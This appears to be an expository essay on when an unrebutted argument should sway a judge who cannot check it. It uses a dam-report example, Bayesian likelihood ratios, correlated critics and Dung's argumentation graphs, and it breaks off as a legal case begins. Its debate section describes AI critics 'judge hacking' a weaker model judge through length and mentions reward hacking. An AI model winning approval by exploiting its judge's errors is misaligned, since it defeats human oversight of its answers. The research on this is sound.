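# When an unrebutted argument should persuade a judge who cannot evaluate it

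## The judge, the argument and the missing rebuttal

People often have to decide whether to accept an argument they cannot check. A patient weighs a surgeon's reasons for operating, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use AI models to grade the reasoning of more capable ones. The judge, meaning the person or model that must decide, lacks the expertise or time to check each step of the argument, but can usually see whether anyone has refuted it. How much the lack of a refutation should count is an old question in the theory of argument, and it also arises in law, cryptography and the design of AI systems.

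Suppose a town council owns an old dam. The reservoir behind it has been empty for some years, and the council must decide whether to refill it. An engineering firm has written a report that argues in 100 steps, starting from a survey of the foundations, that the dam will hold. No councillor can follow the calculations. The council has published the report, and nobody has refuted it. Should the lack of a refutation make the councillors more willing to refill the reservoir, and if so, by how much?

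A rebuttal is a reply that claims to show a flaw in an argument, and it may be right or wrong. The dam report is an unrebutted argument in the sense that no apparently successful rebuttal has reached the council. It counts as unrebutted whether the council has received no rebuttals or has received a dozen and the engineers have answered each one to everyone's satisfaction.

### Two intuitions about silence

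One answer is that the councillors should ignore the silence. In 1690 John Locke described the opposite move, which he called *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, the argument from ignorance. One party to a dispute requires the other to accept the proof on offer or "to assign a better". Locke objected that failing to find a better way does not prove the other party right. The French research laboratory ICAR reconstructs the exchange turn by turn in *Argument From IGNORANCE*. In the council chamber, the same exchange would begin with a councillor saying she has doubts. The engineer would ask which step is wrong, or whether she has a better analysis. If she could offer neither, the engineer would tell her that she must therefore vote to refill.

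Locke's doubter is at least given a proof. Later textbooks widened the fallacy to include inferring that a claim is true because there is no evidence against it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* recounts. Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic* (1961) listed it among eighteen informal fallacies that many came to regard as the core ones. In an example from *Argumentum ad Ignorantiam*, part of a Lander University logic course, one speaker calls sending astronauts to Mars impractical. The other disagrees but, when pressed for a reason, only invites the first to prove him wrong, so he has offered no argument to refute. The dam report, by contrast, contains 100 steps, any of which a competent engineer could attack, so the lack of a successful attack could at least in principle be evidence for its conclusion.

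Elsewhere, people sensibly treat the absence of a known problem as evidence. They trust a theorem they cannot follow because mathematicians have checked the proof, and they take a medicine because years of use have turned up no serious side effects. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares the inference that ghosts exist because nobody has proven that they don't with the inference that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. Only the inference about the drug is at all persuasive. A proper trial would reveal a toxic drug's effects, so a clean trial is a reason to think the drug is safe, whereas nobody has run a trial that would have revealed that ghosts don't exist.

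Their picnic example comes closer to the council's position. The organiser of a staff picnic tells you that Smith hasn't said he is not coming. If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, that is no reason to expect Smith. If everyone has replied, you can count on him, and in between, your confidence should rise with the number of replies. Hahn and colleagues then gave 72 students arguments that drew on a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes or a newspaper archive. Some had the same form as the ghost argument: the source has no record that the thing is absent, so it is present. Such arguments scored 3.36 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, but the score rose to 6.16 for a book in the library catalogue. This suggests that ordinary readers do not reject the form outright, but judge it at least roughly by how complete the source is.

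Cryptographers rely on the same idea but are wary of it. *Schneier's Law*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, says that anyone can create a cipher that they can't break themselves, but that only years of analysis by the best people in the field can show that others can't break it either. Schneier's *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* says, within a few lines, that nothing home-grown can match the confidence that the encryption method RSA offers after 20 years of review, and that a standard security review can prove a system insecure but never secure.

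HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, had reached the third round of a selection process at NIST, the US standards agency. Two years of expert review had missed its weakness, as Paganini (2026) noted in *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research*. In July 2026, researchers announced an attack that significantly weakens the scheme, which they had found using the AI model Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). When The Hacker News (2026) checked the public discussion thread the next day, nobody had replied. The attack was unrebutted, but this was very weak evidence that it worked, since outsiders had had only about a day to examine it. Later that day, HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme. The two years without a successful attack had been much better evidence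 for HAWK's security than the day without a reply was for the attack, but HAWK still turned out to have a serious weakness.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A councillor who says the report "stands" might mean that it is sound, that the dam is safe, that no rebuttal exists, or that no rebuttal has reached the council. The council can observe only the last of these.

An argument is sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion; otherwise it is flawed. Logicians often also require that the premises could not be true while the conclusion was false, but hardly any engineering report meets that standard. Even if the engineers' premises are all true and make it very likely that the dam is safe, an unforeseen landslide could still break it.

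A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Step 61 may contain an arithmetic error even though the dam is safe. A critic who exposes the error has refuted the report but has not shown that the dam would fail. The council then relies on whatever else it knows, such as that the dam held water for decades before anyone emptied the reservoir.

A flawed report may have no rebuttal, because years can pass before anyone writes one. Critics also make mistakes, so a sound report may have several rebuttals, and a mistaken one may convince a council that cannot check rebuttals any better than it can check reports. A rebuttal may also exist without reaching the council. If a retired geologist has written four damning pages about the clay under the east bank but left them in a drawer, the report remains unrebutted as far as the councillors are concerned.

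The textbook fallacy is to hear no rebuttal and conclude that the dam is safe. A careful councillor would ask whether somebody has a rebuttal that the council has not heard, whether the report has a flaw that nobody has written up, and how much the case for the dam's safety depends on this one report.

Adopting the report is different from believing it. ICAR describes a meeting at which a speaker makes a proposal, meets a long silence and declares the proposal adopted because nobody objected. The speaker is hard to fault, having never claimed that the proposal is the only workable one. Martin Hinton finds the same distinction between two textbook definitions of the fallacy. In Copi and Cohen's, the arguer claims that something is true, while in Zarefsky's, the arguer only assumes it. Councils need rules for getting through an agenda, and such a rule may well permit them to proceed, but it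 does not settle how confident the members should be that the dam will hold.

### Debate and consultancy

Much the same problem arises in AI safety when people must judge answers they cannot check unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI agents through a game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and treat it as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings but not others.

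"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it no longer expects any further statement to change the judge's mind. It shouldn't end just because the judge feels certain, since a judge who had forgotten about passports would have felt certain as soon as Bob said Bali. All the points and counterpoints about the holiday form a tree too large to show anyone. The judge sees only one path through it, but the point where a strong opponent resigns instead of replying is evidence about the rest of the tree.

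The inference is easiest to see in a version of the game that uses photographs. Two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, the judge cannot see it, and each debater may reveal only one pixel. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If Bob reveals nothing, Irving and colleagues treat this as an admission that Alice is telling the truth. The inference is strong because Bob knows the answer, wants to win and can immediately prove a lie to a judge who only has to recognise a colour.

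A dispute over a 100-step report is harder to settle than one over a single pixel. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never seen. Alice claims that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 contains the first mistake. Because she has said "first", she cannot retreat to an earlier lemma when Bob defends this one, and the two can narrow their dispute to a single inference that the judge might be able to check. In the same way, a critic who names step 61 as the first error in the dam report accepts steps 1 to 60. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and they wonder whether an agent might slip in a hidden flaw that the other fails to point out. They also warn that debate needs opponents of similar strength, since a much stronger agent may lie in ways that the weaker one cannot refute.

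Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy, the usual comparison for debate. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can question the adviser but hears from no opponent. The judges in their experiment answered hard questions about science fiction stories they had not read, relying on arguments from people who had read them and on short verbatim quotations those people chose to reveal. In a debate, the opposing expert could produce a passage that a dishonest expert had left out. In a consultancy nobody could, so an unanswered claim shows only that there was nobody to answer it. The same is true when a council hears from one engineering firm and appoints no reviewer.

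Debate did better than consultancy in that experiment, but having an opponent did not guarantee a reply. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had ended the session after a single round or right after changing their mind, which left the debaters no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning.

The question has become pressing because developers now use weaker judges to train stronger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model both to write solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them. A smaller model, kept fixed during training, acted as judge, reading each solution with its critique and voting eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes for the solution, and the critic received the remainder. In the basic version the critic speaks last, so every criticism reaches the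 judge unrebutted, however poor it is. A longer version gives the solver one reply, which then goes unanswered. Any debate of fixed length gives one side the last word, and the weaker judge has to decide how much weight to give the fact that nobody answered it.

Debaters can also exploit a judge who gets this wrong. Kenton and colleagues found in early trials that critics without a word limit won almost every exchange, because their critiques grew long and the judge favoured length. Researchers use the term judge hacking for winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. Human judges are vulnerable too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human and AI judges on unfamiliar scientific topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and they say that advanced systems may learn to exploit people's prior beliefs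 and biases.

### What a rebuttal must get through

The forum post *The failure of counter-arguments argument* makes one of the boldest cases for trusting an unrebutted argument. It considers the argument that advanced AI poses serious risks, and attributes 30% of that argument's strength to its content and 70% to critics' failure to refute it. On this view, a reader who looks for a flaw alone and finds none has learned little, but the failure of many knowledgeable critics with a motive to find one is stronger evidence.

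The replies to the post gave reasons why an argument could seem unrebutted to a reader even if it were flawed. One commenter asked whether the author was assuming that effective criticisms, if they existed, would appear where readers could expect to find them. The author said yes and thought the assumption reasonable. The commenter answered that whoever controls a discussion can let in only the bad criticisms. Another pointed out that much of the case for AI risk had long been available only in inconvenient formats, so good critics may never have engaged with it. Others doubted that a reader who already holds a strong belief can tell whether a criticism of it has succeeded. These objections don't depend on finding a flaw in the argument itself.

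The council will learn of a flaw in the dam report only if somebody competent checks the report, rather than just downloading it, and finds the flaw. A wrong unit in step 12 might take an afternoon to find, but an error that depends on thirty steps at once might take longer than any unpaid reader will give it. A dishonest author can also build an obfuscated argument, whose flaw is very hard for even an expert to locate. The finder must then report the flaw, and an engineer who hopes for work from the same firm may prefer to keep quiet. For the council to hear the objection, the letter must get past the planning office and onto the agenda before the vote. Finally, the councillors, who could not follow the report, must recognise that the objection is a good one.

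If the process fails at any one of these points, the council is left with the same file with no rebuttal in it. In the photograph game, nearly all of the process is reliable, because Bob has already seen the picture and the judge is waiting for his pixel. On the first day of the HAWK thread, outside experts had barely begun to look. The dam report lies somewhere between these cases. How far a councillor should move towards refilling the reservoir depends on how likely it is that a rebuttal would have reached the council by now if the report were flawed.

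## How far a missing rebuttal should move belief

The calculation needs two probabilities. The rebuttal probability, h, is the chance that a rebuttal would have reached the council by now if the dam report were flawed. The false rebuttal rate, f, is the chance that an apparently successful rebuttal would have reached it by now even if the report were sound. "Silence" here means the absence of any apparently successful rebuttal, even if critics have attacked the report and failed.

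### The likelihood ratio of silence

If the report is sound, the probability of silence is 1 − f. If it is flawed, the probability is 1 − h. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the silence is if the report is sound than if it is flawed:

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − f) / (1 − h)

By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, a councillor should multiply her earlier odds on the report by this ratio. If she began at even odds (50%) and the ratio is 3, she should end at 3 to 1, or 75%.

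A councillor can estimate h by multiplying the chances of the steps that a rebuttal must get through, taking each on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that someone competent examines the report, a 0.5 chance that they find the flaw, a 0.7 chance that they report it, and a 0.9 chance that the council receives the objection and sees that it is a good one. Then h is about 0.25. If sound reports never draw convincing rebuttals, f is 0 and the ratio is 1/0.75, or about 1.3. If the councillor began at even odds, she should now put the chance that the report is sound at only about 57%.

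None of those steps looks hopeless, but the product of their probabilities is smaller than the smallest one. Improving the weakest step therefore helps most. If the council could guarantee a hearing for every objection, belief after silence would rise from 57% to 58%, but if it could hire examiners certain to find any flaw, belief would rise to 67%. With a chance of 0.95 at every step, h is about 0.81, the ratio is 5.4 and belief reaches about 84%, which still leaves roughly one chance in six that the report is flawed. The ratio becomes large only as h gets close to 1. It is 2 when h is 0.5, 10 when h is 0.9 and 100 when h is 0.99.

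Even odds are only a convenient starting point. A report that a clever advocate picked out of many may deserve lower starting odds.

### Silence as a negative test result

Psychologists have used the same arithmetic to explain why some arguments from ignorance are better than others. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) applies the approach to other supposed fallacies, such as begging the question, and concludes that each form's strength depends on its content.

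Hahn and colleagues compare the absence of a known problem to a negative result from a medical test. How much the result means depends on the test's sensitivity (the chance that it detects a problem that exists) and its false positive rate, which are h and f for the dam report. They add that the ghost argument also starts from a low prior belief in ghosts, which a ratio close to 1 barely changes.

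They also show that, at even prior odds and with a test that is better than chance, a positive result should move belief further than a negative one whenever false alarms are rarer than misses. This applies to the council. With f at 0, a rebuttal would lower its belief in the report from 50% to zero, while silence raises it by only seven points.

People's judgements move roughly as the theory predicts. Hahn and colleagues gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport, and asked how convinced one of the speakers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings averaged 4.53 for arguments that something was true and 4.27 for arguments that it was not. The reliability of the source made about nine times as much difference. Ratings averaged 5.58 for arguments from sources such as a research body, and 3.21 for those from sources such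 as passers-by interviewed on television. Nobody asked the participants to estimate h, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have stopped at 57%.

### When silence counts against an argument

If f is greater than h, the ratio falls below 1 and the absence of a rebuttal should lower belief. For example, a physicist who is sent many supposed disproofs of relativity may throw most of them away unread, so the chance that a flawed one has a published rebuttal, h, might be only 0.05. A sound disproof would attract far more attention, and somebody might well publish a mistaken rebuttal that looked successful, say with a chance f of 0.2. The ratio is then 0.8/0.95, or 0.84, and a reader who began at even odds should drop to 46% on learning that no one has rebutted the disproof.

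For f to exceed h, critics must pay more attention to sound arguments than to flawed ones, which can happen when they recognise a crank from his first paragraph and ignore him. Mistaken rebuttals alone are not enough to produce this result. If they were equally common for sound and flawed arguments, they would make silence rarer by the same factor in both cases and leave the ratio unchanged.

An argument can also suffer from what its own supporters leave out. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) showed 95 Cardiff undergraduates a fictional application from James, a pupil who wanted to study mathematics at university. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, read a reference and rated him again. One group read only that James was punctual and did his best to look smart, in a reference from the mathematics teacher who had taught him throughout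 his advanced course. A second group read only the same remark, from a personal tutor who met him once a term. A third group read the teacher's warm account of his mathematical ability, followed by the remark about punctuality.

The remark lowered ratings when the teacher had nothing else to report. It raised them when it followed the warm account, and it had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor. Harris and colleagues explain this with a model in which the teacher can call James a good mathematician, call him a poor one or not mention his ability. Not mentioning it counts against James if a teacher is more likely to leave it out when he isn't good at mathematics than when he is. A tutor who barely knows James might leave it out either way.

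At the end, the students estimated these probabilities themselves. Of the 62 who had read only the weak remark and gave estimates, four gave figures under which the omission should not have hurt James, and none of the four had marked him down. Predictions based on each student's estimates had a correlation of 0.43 with the actual ratings. These results give modest support, since the difference between teacher and tutor was significant only on a one-sided test, and some students may have chosen estimates to fit the ratings they had already given.

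The same reasoning applies to a weak attack. If a capable engineer who wants to discredit the dam report complains only about its page numbering, the councillors can infer that she found nothing worse. Harris and colleagues cite experiments by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) in which hearing a weak argument for one side of a dispute could raise people's confidence in the other side.

### Critics who share a blind spot

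A council can raise h, the chance that a flawed argument is rebutted, by inviting more critics. Suppose each critic has a 0.3 chance of finding the flaw, and any critic who finds it will report it and get a hearing. If ten critics miss flaws independently, the chance that all ten miss this one is 0.7^10, or about 0.028. If sound arguments are never rebutted (f = 0), the critics' silence has a likelihood ratio of about 35, which raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 97%.

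Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the flaw is of a kind none of them can see, perhaps because they all trained in the same methods. The chance that all ten miss it becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.028, or about 0.22, so the ratio drops to about 4.5 and belief to 82%. Adding more critics of the same kind cannot raise the ratio above 1/0.2, or 5.

| Number of critics | Ratio if they miss flaws independently | Ratio if there is a 0.2 chance that all are blind to the flaw |
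|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 35 | 4.5 |
| 20 | about 1,250 | 4.98 |

If an eleventh critic has the same 0.3 chance of finding the flaw but does not share the blind spot, the ratio rises from 4.5 to 6.4. No number of additional critics who share the blind spot could raise it that far.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the general formula for AI auditors that share components with the system they audit. They borrow it from reliability engineering, which uses it to estimate how many failures of a machine and its backup have a common cause. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* is the classic test of whether separately developed programs fail independently. The 27 versions they tested failed together far more often than independence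 would predict. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that even reviewers with no component in common tend to miss the same hard cases, so choosing critics from different places does not remove the whole problem.

Critics may also share a blind spot because they are all reading the same document. Condorcet proved that a large enough jury of independent and fairly competent jurors is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004) point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors who see the same evidence are not independent in the way his theorem requires. If the engineering firm left a bad borehole out of its survey, a thousand readers of the published report could all miss it.

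Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found much the same pattern after planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving the papers to eleven AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. If the systems had missed errors independently, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. The seven missed errors were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure. Running the same model three times caught nothing new. If the whole panel reported no flaw of the kinds Litvak planted, the likelihood ratio in favor of there being none would be at most 1/0.07, or about 14. The true figure may be lower, since Litvak did not measure how often the systems raised false alarms.

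Evidence from AI judges is consistent with this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators, who were themselves divided on some items. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimates that the nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones.

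Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even across companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were each right 91–93% of the time. The models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If two critics each missed 8% of flaws independently, the likelihood ratio from their joint silence would be about 156. If they missed flaws together 7.7 times as often, it would be about 20.

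Hossain and colleagues also found that adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's independent information from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. This gain may matter more for criticism than for voting, because a weak critic is useful if it finds even one real flaw that the others missed, while weak judges can outvote better ones.

### Armstrong's 70 per cent

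Stuart Armstrong's *The failure of counter-arguments argument* uses the same theorem. If a successful critique would have lowered your confidence, a failed one must raise it. Armstrong calls this conservation of expected evidence: the beliefs you might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, must average to your current belief. In the first dam example, the council had about a 13% chance of receiving a rebuttal, which would have lowered its belief in the report to zero, and an 87% chance of silence, which raised it to 57%. The weighted average is 50%. How much a failed critique should raise belief depends on how likely the critique was to succeed.

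Armstrong gives an argument's content 30% of the credit for persuading a reader and its critics' failure to rebut it 70%. Since likelihood ratios multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. If reading the argument doubles a reader's odds, the critics' failure must multiply them by about 5 to account for 70% of the credit. With no false rebuttals, that takes an h of 0.8, nearly as high as in the dam example where every step succeeds 95% of the time. If reading the argument triples the odds, h must be 0.92. When h is only 0.25, the split holds only if reading the argument raises the odds by a mere 13% or so. So 70% may be right for a much-studied argument and far too high for a neglected one. Armstrong says the figure would be higher still if the most prominent AI researchers had seriously attempted a refutation.

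Armstrong has a good reason, though, to put weight on failed criticisms. An engineer who publishes a weak objection to the dam report has evidently examined it and was willing to speak. Suppose he would have published the weak objection whenever he found nothing better, and that the councillors would have recognised a good one. Then the only remaining doubt is whether he could have found a flaw if there was one. If the chance that he could is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and belief rises to 67%, compared with 57% when the councillors knew only that no rebuttal had arrived.

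One commenter argued that if experts' failure to refute an argument supports it, their failure to be convinced by it counts against it. Suppose a sound argument would have convinced the experts by now with probability 0.6, and a flawed one with probability 0.2. The ratio for their remaining unconvinced is then 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. This exactly cancels the ratio of 2 from their failed attack if the two are independent once we know whether the argument is sound.

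Another commenter replied that this is strong evidence only if a good argument would probably have convinced the experts, and asked whether one would convince an expert creationist. If a good argument has a 0.02 chance of convincing the creationist and a bad one has a 0.01 chance, the ratio is 0.99 and the creationist's resistance can be ignored. In the thread, a defender of the AI risk argument called the experts' doubts a small worry because there were reasons to suspect they were not being rational about it. But experts who dismiss an argument without thinking about it have not looked for its flaws either, so h falls too.

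Critics may also repeat one another. A commenter suggested that if a hundred experts make the same mistaken objection, those after the first few add little. Somebody answered that the repetition was informative because it showed that the experts could find nothing better. The reply was that an obvious but slightly wrong objection might have satisfied them all and stopped them looking further. In the formula, this dispute is about the size of the experts' shared blind spot. If ten critics each have a 0.3 chance of finding a flaw that exists, but they all succeed or fail together, the ratio is 1.4 instead of 35.

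Some groups of critics repeat one another more than others. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for different human reviewers. The silence of ten AI reviewers who keep repeating one another should probably persuade a judge less than the silence of ten equally skilled people who don't, although critics who make the same points don't necessarily miss the same flaws.

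The most damaging objection is that believers may be unable to tell a good rebuttal from a bad one. Suppose a councillor who has staked her career on the dam would recognise a sound rebuttal only one time in ten. Even if every flaw in the report were pointed out to her, h would be 0.1 and the ratio 1.1, so her belief should rise only from 50% to about 53%, although the report will seem to her to have survived every objection.

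Some commenters supported this reply with the "backfire effect", the claim that strong counterevidence makes believers more certain. Another commenter doubted that finding, with reason, since the studies collected on gwern.net under *backfire effect* include a failed attempt to replicate it with flu vaccines. The objection holds without the effect, because it is enough that believers often fail to recognise a good rebuttal.

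An onlooker also can't settle the matter by seeing who had the last word. Econlib's *the bayesian prisoners dilemma* points out that if people treat silence as an admission of defeat, both sides have a reason to argue forever. If the engineers would answer every objection whether or not they had a good answer, their answering has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### From the report to the dam

The councillors care about the report because they care about the dam. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula that connects the two. Applied here, it is:

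P(dam holds) = P(holds if report is sound) × P(sound) + P(holds if report is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the dam has a 99% chance of holding if the report is sound and, because it has held water for decades, an 80% chance if the report is flawed. At even odds on the report, the councillors should give the dam an 89.5% chance of holding. If silence raises their belief in the report to 57%, their belief in the dam rises to only about 91%. Under the excellent process, which raises belief in the report to 84%, it rises to 96%. If the dam had a bad history and only a 30% chance of holding if the report is flawed, the three figures would be about 65%, 69% and 88%. Silence therefore matters more when the conclusion depends heavily on the one argument. These calculations assume that silence is evidence about the dam only because it is evidence about the report. If engineers try harder to refute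 a report when they privately think the dam is dangerous, their silence should raise belief in the dam slightly more.

Ord and colleagues designed the formula for very unlikely disasters, where it has the largest effect. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if the report is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If critics have a 0.2 chance of sharing a blind spot, their silence divides the odds of a flaw by at most 5, however many of them there are. Even a division by 5 leaves the chance of catastrophe at about one in five million, 200 times the report's figure.

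A second argument can help more than a longer period without a rebuttal to the first, if the two arguments' flaws are independent. If two such reports each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about two in a billion. For the council, this means hiring another firm to drill its own boreholes.

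## Rules that accept an argument until it is answered

Courts, committees and some computer programs follow rules under which an argument stands until somebody answers it. The rules set who has to answer, by when and with what, so a judge can reach a verdict without estimating probabilities to decide how much a missing rebuttal should count.

### Arguments as points, attacks as arrows

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the best-known mathematical version of such a rule in 1995. It ignores the content of arguments and represents each one as a point, with an arrow to every argument that it attacks. The task is to work out from the arrows alone which arguments to accept.

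Dung's most cautious solution is the grounded extension. You find it by accepting every argument that has no attackers and rejecting every argument that an accepted one attacks. You then accept any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeat until nothing changes. More formally, a set of arguments S defends an argument X if S contains an attacker of each of X's attackers, and F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends. For a finite graph, you get the grounded extension by starting with the empty set and applying F until the set stops growing.

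Suppose the dam report, A, is the only argument in the council's file. It has no attackers, so F(∅) = {A} and the council accepts it. The retired geologist then sends the council the four pages about clay under the east bank, B, which attack A. Now B is the only argument without an attacker, so F(∅) = {B}. B defends nothing except itself, so the calculation stops and the council rejects the report. The engineers then find a contractor's record, C, according to which the builders dug the clay out. Nothing attacks C, so F(∅) = {C}. C attacks the report's only attacker, so F({C}) = {A, C}. Another round adds nothing, and the council accepts the report again. Logicians call this reinstatement.

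| Arguments on file | Attacks | Accepted | Verdict on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | A | accept |
| A, B | B on A | B | reject |
| A, B, C | B on A, C on B | A, C | accept |
| A, B, C, D | B on A, C on B, D on C | B, D | reject |

D might be a photograph showing that the builders removed only half the clay. In a chain like this one, the verdict goes to whoever wrote last, and critics have had the least time to examine that person's argument. If the contractor's record arrived yesterday, there may be only a 0.2 chance that a flaw in it would have come to light. If none has, a councillor who first gave the record even odds of being sound should now put the chance at about 56%. If the geologist is right unless the record answers the letter, the report is also at most about 56% likely to be sound. The graph still marks the report "accepted", as it did before anybody had written in.

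Two arguments can also attack each other, as B and C do if the geologist replies that the clay is still there and the record must be false. Every argument then has an attacker, so F(∅) is empty and the council must leave all three undecided. Dung also defined solutions that can accept more arguments, under which {A, C} and {B} are each defensible, but these give the council no way to choose between the two.

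The verdict depends only on the attacks that people have entered. If the report is the only argument on file, the rule accepts it no matter how many engineers have studied it, even if none have. An accepted argument is probably sound only if the graph is nearly complete, which means the rebuttal probability must be close to 1.

Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, retells a case in which a counterargument took years to appear. In 1985 the J. Paul Getty Museum in California paid seven million dollars for a kouros, a Greek statue of a standing youth. The geologist Stanley Margolis argued that no forger could have made it, because the stone's surface had lost magnesium through a process that takes centuries. In the 1990s the marine chemist Miriam Kastner produced the same change in a laboratory. Before that experiment, the museum could have published Margolis's argument worldwide without drawing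 this reply. The statue's paperwork was easier to attack, since a letter dated 1952 carried a postcode that did not exist until 1972. By the time Walton wrote, the museum's label described the statue as either Greek, from about 530 BC, or a modern forgery.

Dung's graph also doesn't represent how good an attack is. If somebody writes in to say that the dam is cursed, and the council enters this as an attack, the council can't accept the report until an engineer replies. Later systems add strengths. In ASPIC+, one of the programs Walton describes, whether an attack succeeds depends on how the conflicting arguments compare. But somebody must supply that comparison, and the councillors can't.

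An attack can undermine an argument without showing that its conclusion is false. The philosopher John Pollock gave the example of an object that looks red. Learning that a red light is shining on it removes the reason for thinking that it is red, but doesn't show that it isn't. Pollock called this an undercutting defeater, and called a reason to think the conclusion false a rebutting defeater. The geologist's letter might only undercut the report, leaving open whether the dam would hold.

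### Who must speak next

A burden of proof determines who loses if nobody says anything more. In an English civil case, the claimant has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, so the claimant loses if neither side says anything. A presumption lets a claim stand without proof until the other side produces evidence against it. Once one side has produced enough evidence to require an answer, lawyers say that the evidential burden has moved to the opponent, who may then lose by not responding. The burden of ultimately persuading the court stays with the side that had it at the start.

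Walton applies this kind of rule to expert opinion. If an expert in some field makes a claim within that field, the listener may provisionally accept it, but may also ask six critical questions:

- How credible is the source as an expert?
- Is the claim in the expert's field?
- What exactly did the expert assert?
- Is the expert personally trustworthy?
- Do other experts agree?
- What evidence is the claim based on?

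If asking a question were enough to suspend the argument, anybody could suspend it by asking whether an expert is honest. But requiring evidence for every question would rule out some fair ones. For example, a councillor who has never seen the engineers' measurements cannot prove that they are missing, and so could not ask about them.

Walton and the computer scientist Thomas Gordon dealt with this in a program called Carneades, which treats the questions differently. If someone asks what evidence the claim is based on, the person relying on the expert must reply, or the argument fails. If someone asks whether the expert is trustworthy, or whether other experts disagree, the argument stands until the questioner brings some evidence. So the engineers must answer a councillor who asks what measurements step 40 is based on, but a councillor who suggests that they took a bribe needs evidence,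 such as a bank statement.

In both cases, a person who stays silent concedes only that the discussion may go on as if the claim were true. Someone who later raises a good question can reopen the issue.

Carneades also lets its user choose how much proof a conclusion needs, which affects whether an unopposed argument is enough to establish it. Suppose an argument has a weight of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody has entered anything against it. Under the preponderance standard, the strongest argument in favour need only outweigh the strongest one against, so this argument succeeds. The "clear and convincing" standard also requires the favourable argument's weight to exceed a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, the same unopposed argument fails.

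The strictest standard in the program, "beyond reasonable doubt", adds only one condition to "clear and convincing", which is that any opposing argument must be very weak. An unanswered argument meets this condition automatically, even if it has a flaw that nobody has mentioned. If it is clear and convincing, it is therefore also beyond reasonable doubt, unless the user raises the threshold as well.

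All this assumes that people ask the questions they have. Walton warns that lay people tend to defer to experts and that anyone who questions one may look presumptuous. When nobody in the council chamber asks about step 40, the councillors may have no doubts about it, or they may be afraid of looking foolish.

### A holiday illness and four courts

In *Griffiths v TUI (UK) Ltd* (2023), the UK Supreme Court settled how English civil courts should treat an expert whom nobody has challenged. Three lower courts had already ruled on the case, and each appeal had reversed the previous decision.

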